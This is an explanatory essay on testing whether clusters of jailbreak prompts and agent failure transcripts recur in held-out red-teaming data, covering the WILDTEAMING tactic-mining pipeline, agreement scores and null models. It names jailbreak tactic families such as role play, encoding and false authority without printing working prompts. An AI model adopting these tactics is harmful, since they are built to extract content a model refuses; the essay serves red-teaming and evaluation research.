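# Testing whether clusters of jailbreaks and model failures recur in new red-teaming data

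## How attacks are grouped, and what it means for a group to recur

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The usual targets are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers train to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what it would normally refuse. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks as attacks that work through the prompt while the model is in use, with no access to its weights, its training data or the system's internals.

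Models can also fail without an attacker. Many now work as agents, taking a series of actions, such as editing files or browsing websites, to finish a task. A failure transcript is the record of a run in which a model or agent did something wrong. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a mundane example in which an agent computes a total and then stops without saving the report that the task required.

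Researchers collect thousands of jailbreaks and failure transcripts, so they use algorithms to sort them into clusters, which are groups of items that are similar on some measure. A set of clusters becomes a taxonomy when it has names and rules for placing new items, though people also write taxonomies by hand, without clustering. Safety teams use the taxonomy to choose which attacks to test and to report results by category. These uses assume that the clusters are not specific to one dataset. If the next batch of attacks would have produced quite different groups, a test plan built on the old ones has gaps that nobody can see. Researchers can check this by looking for the same clusters in data that was not used to find them, but there are several ways to define both "the same" and "not used".

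### Tactic and harm

A jailbreak has a tactic, which is the method it uses, and a harm, which is what it asks for. Suppose one prompt asks for malware by having the model play a fictional character, a second asks for malware in a cipher, and a third asks for a drug recipe by having the model play a fictional character. These prompts can reasonably be sorted by harm, which groups the first two, or by tactic, which groups the first and third.

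Published taxonomies group attacks in different ways. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, say that existing taxonomies either miss some attack strategies or emphasise categories of risk over techniques. Maple and colleagues sort attacks by mechanism and require every prompt to fall into exactly one category, because overlapping categories make annotators disagree. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, instead gives an attack every label that applies. It also separates the attack's procedure from the model weakness that the attack exploits.

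A clustering algorithm doesn't separate an attack's tactic from its topic unless someone designs it to. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports a clustering of plain harmful requests about cyberattacks, with no jailbreak tactics added. Most categories, including password cracking and keylogging, were each concentrated in a single cluster, since the requests differed mainly in subject matter. Full jailbreak prompts usually contain the same subject words, so clustering whole prompts can easily group them by topic too. If those clusters recurred in new data, that would mainly show that attackers still ask about the same topics, such as password cracking.

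One remedy is to cluster the two parts separately. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) does this for its successful attacks on Llama-3-70B and reports 14 clusters of requests and 9 families of tactics.

### From text to named clusters

The usual pipeline has three steps: embed, group and name. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The common measure of similarity between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

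$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A clustering algorithm groups vectors that lie close together. A language model then reads the members of each group and writes a name or description for it.

An influential early case is *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), from researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities. They took their jailbreaks from ordinary users, who had no instructions to break anything. The mining ran as follows:

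1. The team started from two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept the single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the reply.
2. They fed those prompts to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the ones that drew a reply that a safety classifier judged harmful. That left 16,854 prompts.
3. They read about 200 of these by hand and wrote definitions for 35 tactics.
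4. GPT-4 then went through every prompt. It extracted the plain request underneath, listed the tactics it recognised, and proposed a name and definition for any new one. This gave 105,438 tactics, a little over six per prompt.
5. Finally the team embedded the definitions and clustered them at a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters.

Here the team named the tactics before grouping them, and clustered them by definition because tactics with very different names often had the same definition. The average cluster holds 18 or 19 tactics, but the 20 largest together hold only a small fraction of the total, leaving a very long tail of smaller clusters. The team later generated a safety-training dataset from the mined tactics.

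The filters in the first two steps exclude jailbreaks that the moderation filter missed on both sides of the conversation, as well as those that failed against Tulu2-7B. A dataset's collection process is everything that decides which items enter it (who attacks, which model they attack, what earns a reward, what a filter throws out). The 5,688 clusters describe attacks that passed through this particular collection process.

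### The clusters depend on the settings

The 0.75 threshold is a choice, since jailbreaks have no natural cut-off there. A stricter threshold would generally have split the tactics into more clusters, and a looser one into fewer.

Huang and colleagues show how much one grouping rule can change the results. Their system has a language model explain each failure, embeds the explanation, and subtracts the average vector of the whole collection, since all descriptions of agent failures resemble one another to some degree. It then links pairs of similar failures. These links can chain together, so two dissimilar failures may end up in the same group because both resemble a third. To prevent this, the system requires the average similarity among a group's members to exceed the highest similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin. The system sorted 961 failures into 505 groups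 with this rule, but into only 23 without it, and one of those 23 contained 650 failures.

The size of the margin matters too. At 0.20, the system produced 665 groups, of which only 38 held more than one failure. In a larger set of 1,244 failures, 13 groups contained failures from more than one agent set-up at a margin of 0.05, and 27 did at 0.02. Broad clusters are more likely to recur than narrow ones, so a recurrence figure means little unless the settings are reported with it.

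The choice of embedding can also affect the clusters. HDBSCAN, a popular algorithm, groups texts in dense regions and estimates the number of clusters rather than requiring it in advance. In *LLMs Enable Bag-of-Texts Representations for Short-Text Clustering* (2025), its estimate for the same texts depended on the embedding. *RAILS* (2026) describes a method in which embeddings only suggest candidate labels and a language model makes the final decision. Swapping the embedding changed the average match with known categories by about one point at most, while swapping the language model changed it by several. That design therefore replaces most of the sensitivity to the embedding with sensitivity to the language model. Neither paper worked with jailbreaks, though I see no reason to expect clusters of attack text to be less sensitive to these choices.

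The number of clusters found also depends on the amount of data. When the attack generator in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* ran in a more aggressive mode, it produced more successful attacks, and an analogous analysis found 24 clusters of requests instead of 14. The analysis required at least 15 items per cluster, and more groups will reach that minimum in a larger dataset.

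*Clustering strategy and method selection* (Hennig, 2015) ties each of these decisions to the aim of the analysis, so there is good reason to prefer narrow groups for fixing individual bugs and broad ones for writing a policy document. The decisions are therefore not arbitrary, but a test of recurrence always tests the clusters together with the settings that produced them.

### Three kinds of validation set

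The discovery set is the data in which researchers found the clusters. The validation set is data that they kept out of the finding and use to test the result. Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, review how this works in practice, mostly with examples from medicine. For attack data, three kinds of validation set are worth separating:

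- **A random split of one dataset.** The researchers set aside part of the jailbreaks, often half, before the analysis starts. Both parts come from the same attackers, the same target model and the same weeks.
- **A second round of the same collection process.** The red team runs its exercise again with the same recruitment, rules and filters, and collects new attacks. The medical counterpart is a second group of breast cancer patients from the same tumour banks.
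- **Data from a different process.** Other people attack other models for other reasons, and someone else decides what to keep. In medicine this could mean samples that another team collected in another country.

The two chat logs in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* are only partly separate sources. Their conversations were collected separately, but both logs went through the same moderation filter, the same small target model and the same GPT-4 instructions. The LMSYS prompts gave 2,526 clusters, the WildChat prompts gave 3,903, and the two combined gave 5,688. If the combined list were the two lists merged with duplicates removed, 741 clusters would be common to both, or 29% of the LMSYS clusters and 19% of the WildChat ones. This estimate is rough because pooling the data can itself merge or shift clusters.

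Testing whether a group recurs also requires deciding what population the data represents. Ullmann and colleagues call a clustering inferential when the items are a sample and the researchers want to learn about the population it came from. For breast cancer, that population is everyone with the disease. For jailbreaks, it could be the attacks in this month's logs, the attacks that people will try next year, or every attack that would work. Splitting the data at random can only show whether groups recur within the population that the data was collected from.

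### What can recur

Suppose a red team collects 1,000 jailbreaks in each of two rounds and clusters the rounds separately. Between rounds, the developer retrains the model to resist role-play attacks, and the attackers, who earn a bonus for each success, shift their effort to other attacks.

| Cluster | Share, round one | Success rate, round one | Share, round two | Success rate, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
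| Role play | 50% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Encoding | 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| False authority | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Did the clusters recur? At least five properties are in play, and they give different answers.

The team found three clusters in both rounds. This can count as a finding only because they clustered the second round from scratch. If they had assigned the new prompts to the old clusters, the number would have been three by construction.

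The groups' names also recur, but they are weak evidence of whether two groups are the same. A language model may call the same group "role play" in one round and "fictional framing" in the next, or give one name to two groups with little in common.

**The proportions** do not recur. Encoding doubled its share while role play fell by more than half.

**The attack success rate per cluster** recurs for encoding and false authority but falls sharply for role play. Ullmann and colleagues would class it as an external association, a link between the clusters and a variable not used to form them. Their medical example is patient survival. The success rate may well be the property that matters most to a developer, and it is also the one that a successful defence is supposed to change.

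The table doesn't show where the algorithm drew the boundaries between groups. For example, some prompts use a fictional character who speaks in code. The algorithm might group these with role play in round one and with encoding in round two, where encoded prompts are far more common, and the table would not show the change.

This kind of boundary problem occurs in real data. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) clusters 70% of a dataset, trains a classifier to predict the cluster labels, and compares its predictions for the remaining items with a new clustering of those items. In an authorship dataset, the predicted labels for four clusters largely matched the labels from the new clustering. In a cancer dataset, two of the clusters were partly confused with each other, and the overall agreement score was lower. Reporting only that the cancer clusters "replicated" or "failed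 to replicate" would hide that the confusion was mainly between those two.

Anyone who claims that a cluster of jailbreaks recurs needs to say which property recurs and in what kind of validation set. People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about the value of such a test when attackers chose the items. One view is that researchers should trust a cluster to the extent that it reappears in data they kept out of its discovery. Another is that a second dataset from the same collection process inherits the biases of the first, so only data from a different source counts. A more pessimistic view is that attackers adapt to defences, which limits what any replication can establish, wherever the data comes from. Some would instead judge a taxonomy by whether it helps people find and fix failures, regardless of whether its clusters recur.

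## The case for testing clusters on held-out data

A clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not the data contain any. *Bootstrapping Cluster Analysis Solutions with the R Package ClusBoot* (Gardner-Lubbe, 2024) shows this with 50 random points from a single round cloud. A standard algorithm set to find three clusters divides the points into three. When it is run on 50 new points from the same cloud, it again finds three clusters, but with quite different boundaries.

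Jailbreak clusters are usually meant to describe attacks in general. The data used to form them are poor evidence that they do, because the algorithm would have found clusters in any data. The clusters therefore have to be tested on attacks that weren't used to form them. *Reproducible Clusters from Microarray Research* (Garge, Page and colleagues, 2005) repeats an older point that a classification describing some aspect of a population must be replicable to be useful, meaning that it recurs in further samples from the same population, though being replicable doesn't necessarily make it useful.

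Researchers who build classifiers take it for granted that they should test on held-out data. They wouldn't judge a spam filter by its accuracy on the emails it learned from. Clustering is harder to check because there are no correct labels to compare with. Still, Ullmann and colleagues trace the practice of testing clusters on new data to at least 1969, when Goldstein and Linden clustered patients with alcohol use disorder and repeated the analysis on a validation set. McIntyre and Blashfield in 1980, and Breckenridge in 1989, presented a more systematic version that split a dataset in half and checked whether the clusters from one half reappeared in the other.

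In the following decades, statisticians mostly used such splits to choose the number of clusters instead. They would split the data many times and keep the number that gave the most consistent results. Every item then influenced the choice, so none was left to test it. Ullmann and colleagues propose a framework that returns to the earlier purpose and separates choosing a clustering from validating it.

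### Label transfer and rediscovery

Researchers can use a validation set in two ways. In label transfer, they learn a rule from the discovery set and use it to place each validation item in one of the old clusters. In rediscovery, they rerun the whole clustering procedure on the validation set and compare the results. Ullmann and colleagues call label transfer "result-based" validation, because it carries one result over to new data, and rediscovery "method-based" validation, because it repeats the method.

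Label transfer suits people who already have categories and want to know whether new items behave as expected in them. Curtis and colleagues used it for this reason in a 2012 breast cancer study, since doctors typically want to assign a new patient to a known subtype. They sorted a second group of patients into the subtypes they had found in the first, and the differences in survival between subtypes were similar in both groups. A safety team that sorts incoming attacks into fixed categories has much the same need. But label transfer can't show that clustering the new data would produce the same categories, because it assigns every new item to an existing one.

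Rediscovery is a more demanding test than label transfer because it can fail in a way that label transfer can't. However, the new clusters aren't linked to the old ones, so researchers have to match them. In a 1998 study of adolescents' health habits, De Bourdeaudhuij and Van Oost matched the two sets by hand and compared the average behaviour in each pair. The profiles were similar overall, and both the healthiest and the unhealthiest cluster reappeared. But matching by hand can lead researchers to see the matches they hope for, especially if they rely on the clusters' generated names.

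Researchers can avoid this by both transferring labels from the discovery set to the validation set and clustering the validation set afresh. Each validation item then has two labels, and cross-tabulating them shows whether the same items still belong together.

### The procedure

For a collection of jailbreaks, the full test runs as follows.

1. **Split the data.** Ullmann and colleagues recommend equal halves in most cases, because a small validation set may not be able to show the properties under test. Near-copies of one attack on both sides of the split will inflate every score below.
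2. **Choose the pipeline and freeze it.** Working only with the discovery set, the researchers settle on the embedding model, the instructions for any language model, the clustering algorithm, and its threshold or number of clusters.
3. **Cluster the discovery set.**
4. **Transfer the labels.** A rule learned in step 3 gives each validation attack an old label.
5. **Cluster the validation set afresh,** with the frozen settings and without using the transferred labels.
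6. **Cross-tabulate the two sets of labels and score the agreement.**

The transfer rule in step 4 should fit the clustering algorithm. The simplest rule assigns an item to the cluster with the nearest centroid, the average position of the cluster's members. Akhanli and Hennig (2020), in *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters by aggregation of calibrated clustering validity*, point out that this suits k-means, which also assigns points to the nearest centroid, but not algorithms that can build long, chained clusters. In a chain, an item may be next to members of its own cluster but closer to another cluster's centroid. For single linkage, which joins groups through their closest members, they use the label of the nearest neighbour instead. If the rule doesn't fit the algorithm, some of the disagreement in the table will come from the rule rather than the attacks.

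Freezing the pipeline is also harder with text because some pipelines estimate quantities from the data. ProbeAgent, for example, subtracts the average vector of the whole collection before grouping failures. If researchers compute that average before splitting the data, the validation set influences the discovery clusters. They should reuse the discovery set's average when transferring labels, but compute a new average from the validation set when clustering it afresh.

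Hand-written categories can also leak information between the two halves of a split dataset. Splitting the WILDTEAMING dataset afterwards would be a weak test of whether its 35 hand-written tactics recur, because GPT-4 worked from the same list on both halves. A proper test would require someone to identify tactics in the second half from scratch, without the list.

Ullmann and colleagues found several versions of this problem in published work outside AI. Many studies use the validation results to help choose their method. Others choose the method on the full dataset and only then split it. At least one clustered the discovery and validation data together and treated the result as a separate clustering of the validation data, which probably makes the agreement look better than it is.

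### What goes wrong when researchers try many analyses

The reason for being strict is that people rarely run just one analysis. Someone clustering jailbreaks might try three embedding models, four algorithms and five settings for each, and keep the best-looking of the 60 results. Suppose each analysis had a 5% chance of looking convincing on data with no clusters at all. If the 60 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one looked convincing would be

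$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95.$$

The analyses wouldn't be independent, since they share the same data, so the real figure would be lower, though still well above 5%. A reader who sees only the winning analysis can't correct for this.

Picking the best of many analyses can overfit the method to one dataset, so the result may not replicate on validation data. Ullmann (2022), in *Evaluation of clustering results and novel cluster algorithms*, calls this effect over-optimism and measures it in research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the gut. The research covers four kinds of task, including clustering bacterial genera and clustering samples.

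The same dissertation shows that new algorithms can benefit from this kind of selection too. The Rock algorithm looked promising when it was new but later proved no better in general than its competitors. Ullmann could still make it appear better by tuning the types of data, the parameters and the choice of competing algorithms. Papers that introduce a new way to cluster attacks therefore deserve some suspicion, especially if the inventors also picked the datasets.

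Some decline from discovery to validation is therefore normal. Ullmann and colleagues expect slightly worse values and don't count them as failure, whereas a severe drop suggests that the discovery result was over-optimistic. A validation set protects against over-optimism only while the team makes no changes based on its results. If the team sees a disappointing score, adjusts the threshold and tries again on the same held-out attacks, those attacks have become part of the discovery set.

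### Scoring the agreement

Suppose a red team has found three clusters in its discovery set and named them role play, encoding and false authority. It gives each of another 100 held-out attacks a transferred label, then clusters those attacks afresh into clusters A, B and C.

| Transferred label | Fresh cluster A | Fresh cluster B | Fresh cluster C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
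| Encoding | 3 | 26 | 1 | 30 |
| False authority | 11 | 2 | 17 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The obvious way to match them pairs A with role play, B with encoding and C with false authority. The two labels then agree for 36 + 26 + 17 = 79 attacks, a **raw agreement** of 79%. This is easy to understand but flattering, because two labellings will agree on some items by luck. With these row and column totals, random labels would agree on about 35 attacks. Kappa, which corrects for chance, gives

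$$\kappa=\frac{0.79-0.35}{1-0.35}\approx 0.68.$$

For comparison, Ullmann and colleagues describe a study in which researchers ran this kind of cross-tabulation on data from spinal pain patients and got a kappa of 0.82, which they considered very good agreement.

Both measures need someone to match old clusters with new ones. That is easy with three clusters but not with thousands, particularly if the second run returns a different number. The **adjusted Rand index** avoids matching by looking at pairs of items. It asks how often two attacks that share a transferred label also share a fresh cluster. Let $n_{ij}$ be the count in row $i$ and column $j$, $a_i$ the row totals, $b_j$ the column totals and $n$ the number of items. With

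$$S=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\qquad P=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\qquad Q=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\qquad E=\frac{PQ}{\binom{n}{2}},$$

the index is

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-E}.$$

Here $\binom{m}{2}=m(m-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among $m$ items, $S$ is the number of pairs that both labellings put in the same group, and $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random groupings with the same group sizes.

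In the example there are 4,950 pairs. The transferred labels put 1,650 of them together, the fresh clusters put 1,850 together, and 1,152 are together in both. Chance would give about 617, so

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{1152-617}{1750-617}\approx 0.47.$$

That is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and much weaker than 79% suggests. The index is stricter because an attack that switches clusters is no longer grouped with any of the attacks it leaves behind.

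An average like this can hide one bad cluster among several good ones. **Prediction strength**, from Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, looks for the worst one. For each fresh cluster, it takes all pairs of members and finds the share that the transferred labels also put together. The score is the lowest of these shares:

$$\mathrm{ps}=\min_j\frac{\sum_i n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{b_j(b_j-1)}.$$

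The share is 0.75 for B, 0.72 for C and only 0.56 for A, so the prediction strength is 0.56. A's share is low because A has absorbed 11 attacks that the old rule labelled as false authority, as the table shows. Akhanli and Hennig refine the method by also swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the scores over both directions and several random splits.

Tibshirani and Walther also define a score for single items, which helps find the cases behind a low overall score. An item's score is the share of the other items in its fresh cluster that have the same transferred label. A role-play attack in A shares its label with 35 of the 49 other items, so it scores 0.71. A false-authority attack in A shares its label with only 10 of 49, so it scores 0.20. The team can read the 11 false-authority attacks in A and may find, for instance, that they ask the model to play an official, which would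 fit either category.

Tibshirani and Walther suggest choosing the largest number of clusters whose prediction strength stays above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9. With three clusters the score is only 0.56, so by that rule the red team should not keep three. Merging role play with false authority, and A with C, would raise the score to 0.76 and the adjusted Rand index to 0.70. But the team would be choosing that merger after seeing the table, so it would need new data to test it.

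Tibshirani and Walther, however, meant the 0.8 threshold for choosing the number of clusters, not as a general pass mark, and found that it worked when clusters were well separated. When they simulated four overlapping clusters, their method found all four in only 1 of 50 runs and reported a single cluster in 35. Attack tactics often overlap, as when a fictional character speaks in code, so real tactics could easily score below 0.8.

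They applied prediction strength to data from 85 breast cancer patients, whom an earlier study had sorted into at least four classes. Hierarchical clustering gave scores of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34 for two, three and four clusters, none of which would pass. When they compared the four classes two at a time with k-means, one pair reached 0.92 and another only 0.59. This was an illustration that used fewer genes than the original study, so it doesn't settle whether the classes were real. It does show that a single score for a whole taxonomy can hide large differences between its categories.

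The last measure needs no fresh clustering. The **in-group proportion**, which Kapp and Tibshirani, in *Package 'clusterRepro'*, describe, asks whether items with the same transferred label are neighbours in the new data. Write $\ell(x)$ for the transferred label of item $x$, and $x'$ for its nearest neighbour in the validation set. For cluster $i$,

$$\mathrm{IGP}(i)=\frac{\#\{x:\ell(x)=i\ \text{and}\ \ell(x')=i\}}{\#\{x:\ell(x)=i\}}.$$

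The cross-table isn't enough to compute this proportion, since it doesn't record which attacks are near each other. If 18 of the 30 attacks labelled false authority had a nearest neighbour with that label, the proportion would be 0.60. The measure judges each old cluster separately, so a team can use it to see which of its categories still form clusters. But it tends to give large clusters higher scores. If one category holds 90% of the attacks, most of its members will have a nearest neighbour from the same category whatever the data look like.

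None of these numbers is enough on its own to show whether validation succeeded. Ullmann and colleagues say that this question has no simple yes or no answer, and that most thresholds for such indices are arbitrary. The red team can reasonably conclude that the encoding cluster recurred fairly well, but the boundary between role play and false authority did not.

### High scores without any clusters

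The main objection to all this concerns the high scores. Clusters can replicate very well in data that have none.

Suppose role-play attacks were spread evenly, with no gaps, along a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much fiction they contain, from a single sentence to several pages. If a researcher asked for two clusters, the algorithm would cut the scale near the middle, and the researcher might name the halves "light fiction" and "heavy fiction". The algorithm would cut near the middle again in the validation set, because that is still the best place to divide an even spread in two.

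Say the first cut falls at 0.52 and the second at 0.50. Everything in the fresh light cluster has the old light label. In the fresh heavy cluster, 4% of attacks lie between the two cuts and have the old light label too. The share of pairs there that stay together is

$$0.96^2+0.04^2\approx 0.92.$$

So the prediction strength and the adjusted Rand index are both 0.92. An arbitrary cut through a continuous spread scores much higher than the three tactics in the earlier table, and it passes even the stricter threshold of 0.9.

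*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) analyzes when clustering algorithms give similar results on different samples. Algorithms such as k-means look for the grouping that minimizes a chosen quantity, which in k-means is the total squared distance from items to their centroids. In large samples, stability depends on whether a single grouping achieves the minimum. If one does, every large sample leads to nearly the same grouping, whether or not the borders between clusters follow gaps in the data. If several groupings tie, random differences between samples determine which one the algorithm picks, so the results vary.

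A perfectly round cloud is a case with ties, because a cut through the centre costs the same at any angle. Tibshirani and Walther use this to prove that, for round and well-separated clusters, prediction strength can't exceed about 2/3 in large samples once the algorithm looks for too many. The reasoning is short. Looking for one cluster too many forces the algorithm to cut a round cluster in half, and the two datasets give cuts at unrelated angles. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the second cut divides each half from the first into shares of $1-\theta/\pi$ and $\theta/\pi$. Two random members of a half then stay together with probability

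$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^2,$$

which averages 2/3 when all angles are equally likely, as they are in two dimensions. With many dimensions two random cuts are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the figure falls towards 1/2.

This guarantee fails when a cluster is stretched in one direction, because the optimal cut then runs across it. In Tibshirani and Walther's simulations of 50 datasets with two long, thin clusters that were far apart, their method with k-means found two clusters in 27 runs and four in 19. When the two clusters were close together, it found two in only 7 runs and four in 31. It probably found four because k-means cut each long cluster across the middle, in nearly the same place each time.

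Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. With a larger sample, the arbitrary boundaries between clusters fall in nearly the same place each time, so the replication score goes up. A company with a million logged jailbreaks could report near-perfect replication for categories that are only arbitrary divisions of a continuum.

Stability is also a poor guide to the right level of detail. Akhanli and Hennig give the example of four clear clusters that form two pairs, with the pairs far apart. Grouping the data into two clusters may be even more stable than the correct grouping into four, so a team that relied on stability alone could merge attacks that need different defences.

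Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, also call stability necessary but not sufficient, and want researchers to check generalizability too. However, their generalizability score is the same comparison of transferred and fresh labels. It is a useful check on over-optimism, but the light and heavy fiction clusters would also pass it.

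### Null models

Defenders of held-out testing have a good reply, which is to check what score the procedure gives on a null model, meaning simulated data that has no real clusters but otherwise resembles the real data. For embedded attacks, a simple null model is a single Gaussian cloud (a multidimensional bell curve) with the same average and the same spread in each direction as the real vectors.

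The researchers draw artificial discovery and validation sets from this cloud, each the same size as the original. They run every step of the analysis on these sets, including choosing the number of clusters, and record the final score. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times gives a range of scores that data without clusters can produce. If the red team's index of 0.47 is higher than nearly all of these scores, a single cloud is a poor explanation for its result. If the simulations typically reach 0.60, the team has no evidence of separate tactics.

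The result of a cluster test can depend heavily on the shape of the null model. Tibshirani and Walther compared their method with the gap test, which checks whether clusters are tighter than those in evenly spread reference data. One version of the gap test spread the reference data through a box lined up with the original axes, and the other turned the box to follow the data's main directions. For two long clusters far apart, the first version was wrong in all 50 runs and the second was right in all 50. When the long clusters lay close together, the second version found only one cluster every time. A null model that follows the data's stretch guards well against false clusters but misses some real ones.

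Beating a single Gaussian cloud doesn't show that text data contain separate groups, because a curved spread or a batch of near-identical prompts could produce the same result. Embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to estimate the spread reliably from a few hundred attacks, so researchers may have to reduce the dimensions first and include that step in the frozen pipeline.

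Pipelines that rely on a language model are even harder to test this way, because simulated vectors contain no text for the model to process. For WILDTEAMING, a Gaussian null model could test the final clustering step, but not whether the categories came from GPT-4's extraction of the tactics rather than from the data.

An alternative is to keep the real data and randomise the clusters. Ullmann and colleagues describe how Kapp and Tibshirani did this in 2007 to test breast cancer subtypes reported in an earlier study. Their validation data were samples from different countries. They assigned these samples to randomly placed centroids and compared the resulting in-group proportions with those of the published subtypes. Akhanli and Hennig also generate many random clusterings of the same dataset to judge whether a score is high. In their experiments, the random clusterings often did better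 than the weakest of the established methods, and sometimes better than most of them.

These comparisons work with real text embeddings and need no assumption about the shape of the data. But they only test whether the clusters are better than arbitrary groupings of the same items, so the best way of dividing a continuum could pass even if the data has no separate clusters.

Statisticians commonly test against data without clusters, but Ullmann and colleagues knew of no work that had applied hypothesis testing for clusters to a validation set, and they leave it for future research. The null model for the full procedure is therefore a reasonable extension of existing methods, but it doesn't have a long record of use.

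### The depression subtypes

A dispute in psychiatry shows how much can depend on this comparison. In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues published *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, which used brain scans of 1,188 people from several sites. In 220 patients, they looked for combinations of brain connections that correlated with combinations of symptoms. They found two such dimensions, scored each patient on both, and clustered the patients hierarchically by those scores, which gave four subtypes.

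Classifiers built on the subtypes distinguished patients from healthy people with a sensitivity and specificity of 82% to 93%, and the team tested them on a replication set of 477 people. The subtypes also predicted how well patients responded to magnetic brain stimulation. But using a classifier to sort new people into existing subtypes is a form of label transfer, which can show that the subtypes carry information about new patients even if the patients don't fall into four separate groups.

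In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga and colleagues repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression, anxiety or both. At first it seemed to work again, with strong correlations between brain connections and symptoms. But the procedure had selected those connections because they correlated with symptoms in the same people. When the team shuffled the data and repeated the selection step each time, similarly strong correlations appeared by chance, and those in the original data were no longer statistically significant. The correlations were also far weaker in held-out participants.

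The team then simulated data from a null model, a single Gaussian distribution with no subtypes, and clustered them. The resulting clusters scored about as well as those from the patients' data. The patients' data were therefore compatible with a continuous spread that the algorithm had divided into clusters.

This doesn't prove that depression has no subtypes. The second sample was smaller than the original and included people with anxiety disorders, so real subtypes might have been harder to detect. Dinga and colleagues concluded only that the evidence for distinct subtypes called for caution. Even if the original subtypes were slices of a continuum, they could still predict treatment response, just as a cut-off for high blood pressure can predict strokes without dividing people into two natural kinds.

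## The case for data from a different source

A null model can show that clusters are more than arbitrary cuts through a continuous spread, but it can't show where they came from. If a red team's instructions suggest three approaches and most of its attackers follow them, their attacks will form three distinct clusters. Both halves of a random split will contain all three, so the agreement scores will be high and far above those from simulated data without clusters. A team with different instructions might still have produced quite different clusters.

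The main argument for requiring data from a different source is that splitting one dataset shows only that a single collection process gives consistent results. On this view, evidence about attacks in general has to come from data that other people collected in another way.

### What both halves share

Both halves of a random split share the same collection process and analysis tools. Either the process or the tools can produce a cluster that appears in both halves but nowhere else.

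| Shared by both halves | How it could produce a recurring cluster |
|---|---|
| Attackers | One prolific person opens every prompt in the same way |
| Instructions | The briefing suggests certain tactics, so many people try them |
| Target model | Attackers concentrate on a weakness that only this model has |
| Seed requests | Many attacks rephrase the same few harmful requests |
| Reward | A bonus for each success leads people to repeat what worked |
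| Filters | A filter lets through only attacks of a familiar kind |
| Embedding model | It places texts with the same layout close together, whatever their tactic |
| Judge model | It counts one style of reply as a success, so the dataset fills with attacks that draw it |

*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes a public release in which the prompts in one family of attacks all shared a seed request and differed mainly in a string of characters at the end. To test detectors on other requests, the researchers had to build 850 new prompts, each with a different request. Clustering the whole release would probably group this family tightly in every random split, but that wouldn't show whether the algorithm had recognised the method of attack or only the repeated request.

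The judge, a model that decides whether an attack succeeded, can cause a similar problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares several judges on two datasets, each from work that also proposed one of the judges. Because a judge and its companion dataset may rest on related assumptions about what counts as a successful jailbreak, the study gives more weight to results that hold on both datasets. Clusters of "successful" attacks deserve the same caution if one judge chose them all.

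### Dependence between attacks

Shared attackers also reduce the amount of information in the data. People have habits, so a person's twenty-fifth attack usually adds less than the first attack from someone new. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard way to measure this when one person has written several texts. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people:

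$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{between}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{between}}+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{within}}}.$$

It is 0 if attacks by the same person are no more alike than attacks by different people, and 1 if each person's attacks are identical on the quantity in question. The statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to calculate the design effect, which is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an average. For groups of equal size $m$,

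$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose 40 attackers write 25 attacks each, and the use of role play has a correlation of 0.3 between attacks by the same attacker. The design effect is then $1+24\times0.3=8.2$, so the 1,000 attacks carry about as much information on how common role play is as $1000/8.2\approx122$ independent ones. If 20% of the attacks use role play, treating them all as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 7.

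Asking the same people for more attacks barely helps. If each of the 40 people wrote 250 attacks, the team would have 10,000 attacks but an effective sample of only 132, and more attacks from the same people could never raise it above $40/0.3\approx133$. If the team instead recruited 400 people to write 25 attacks each, it would have the same number of attacks but an effective sample of about 1,220.

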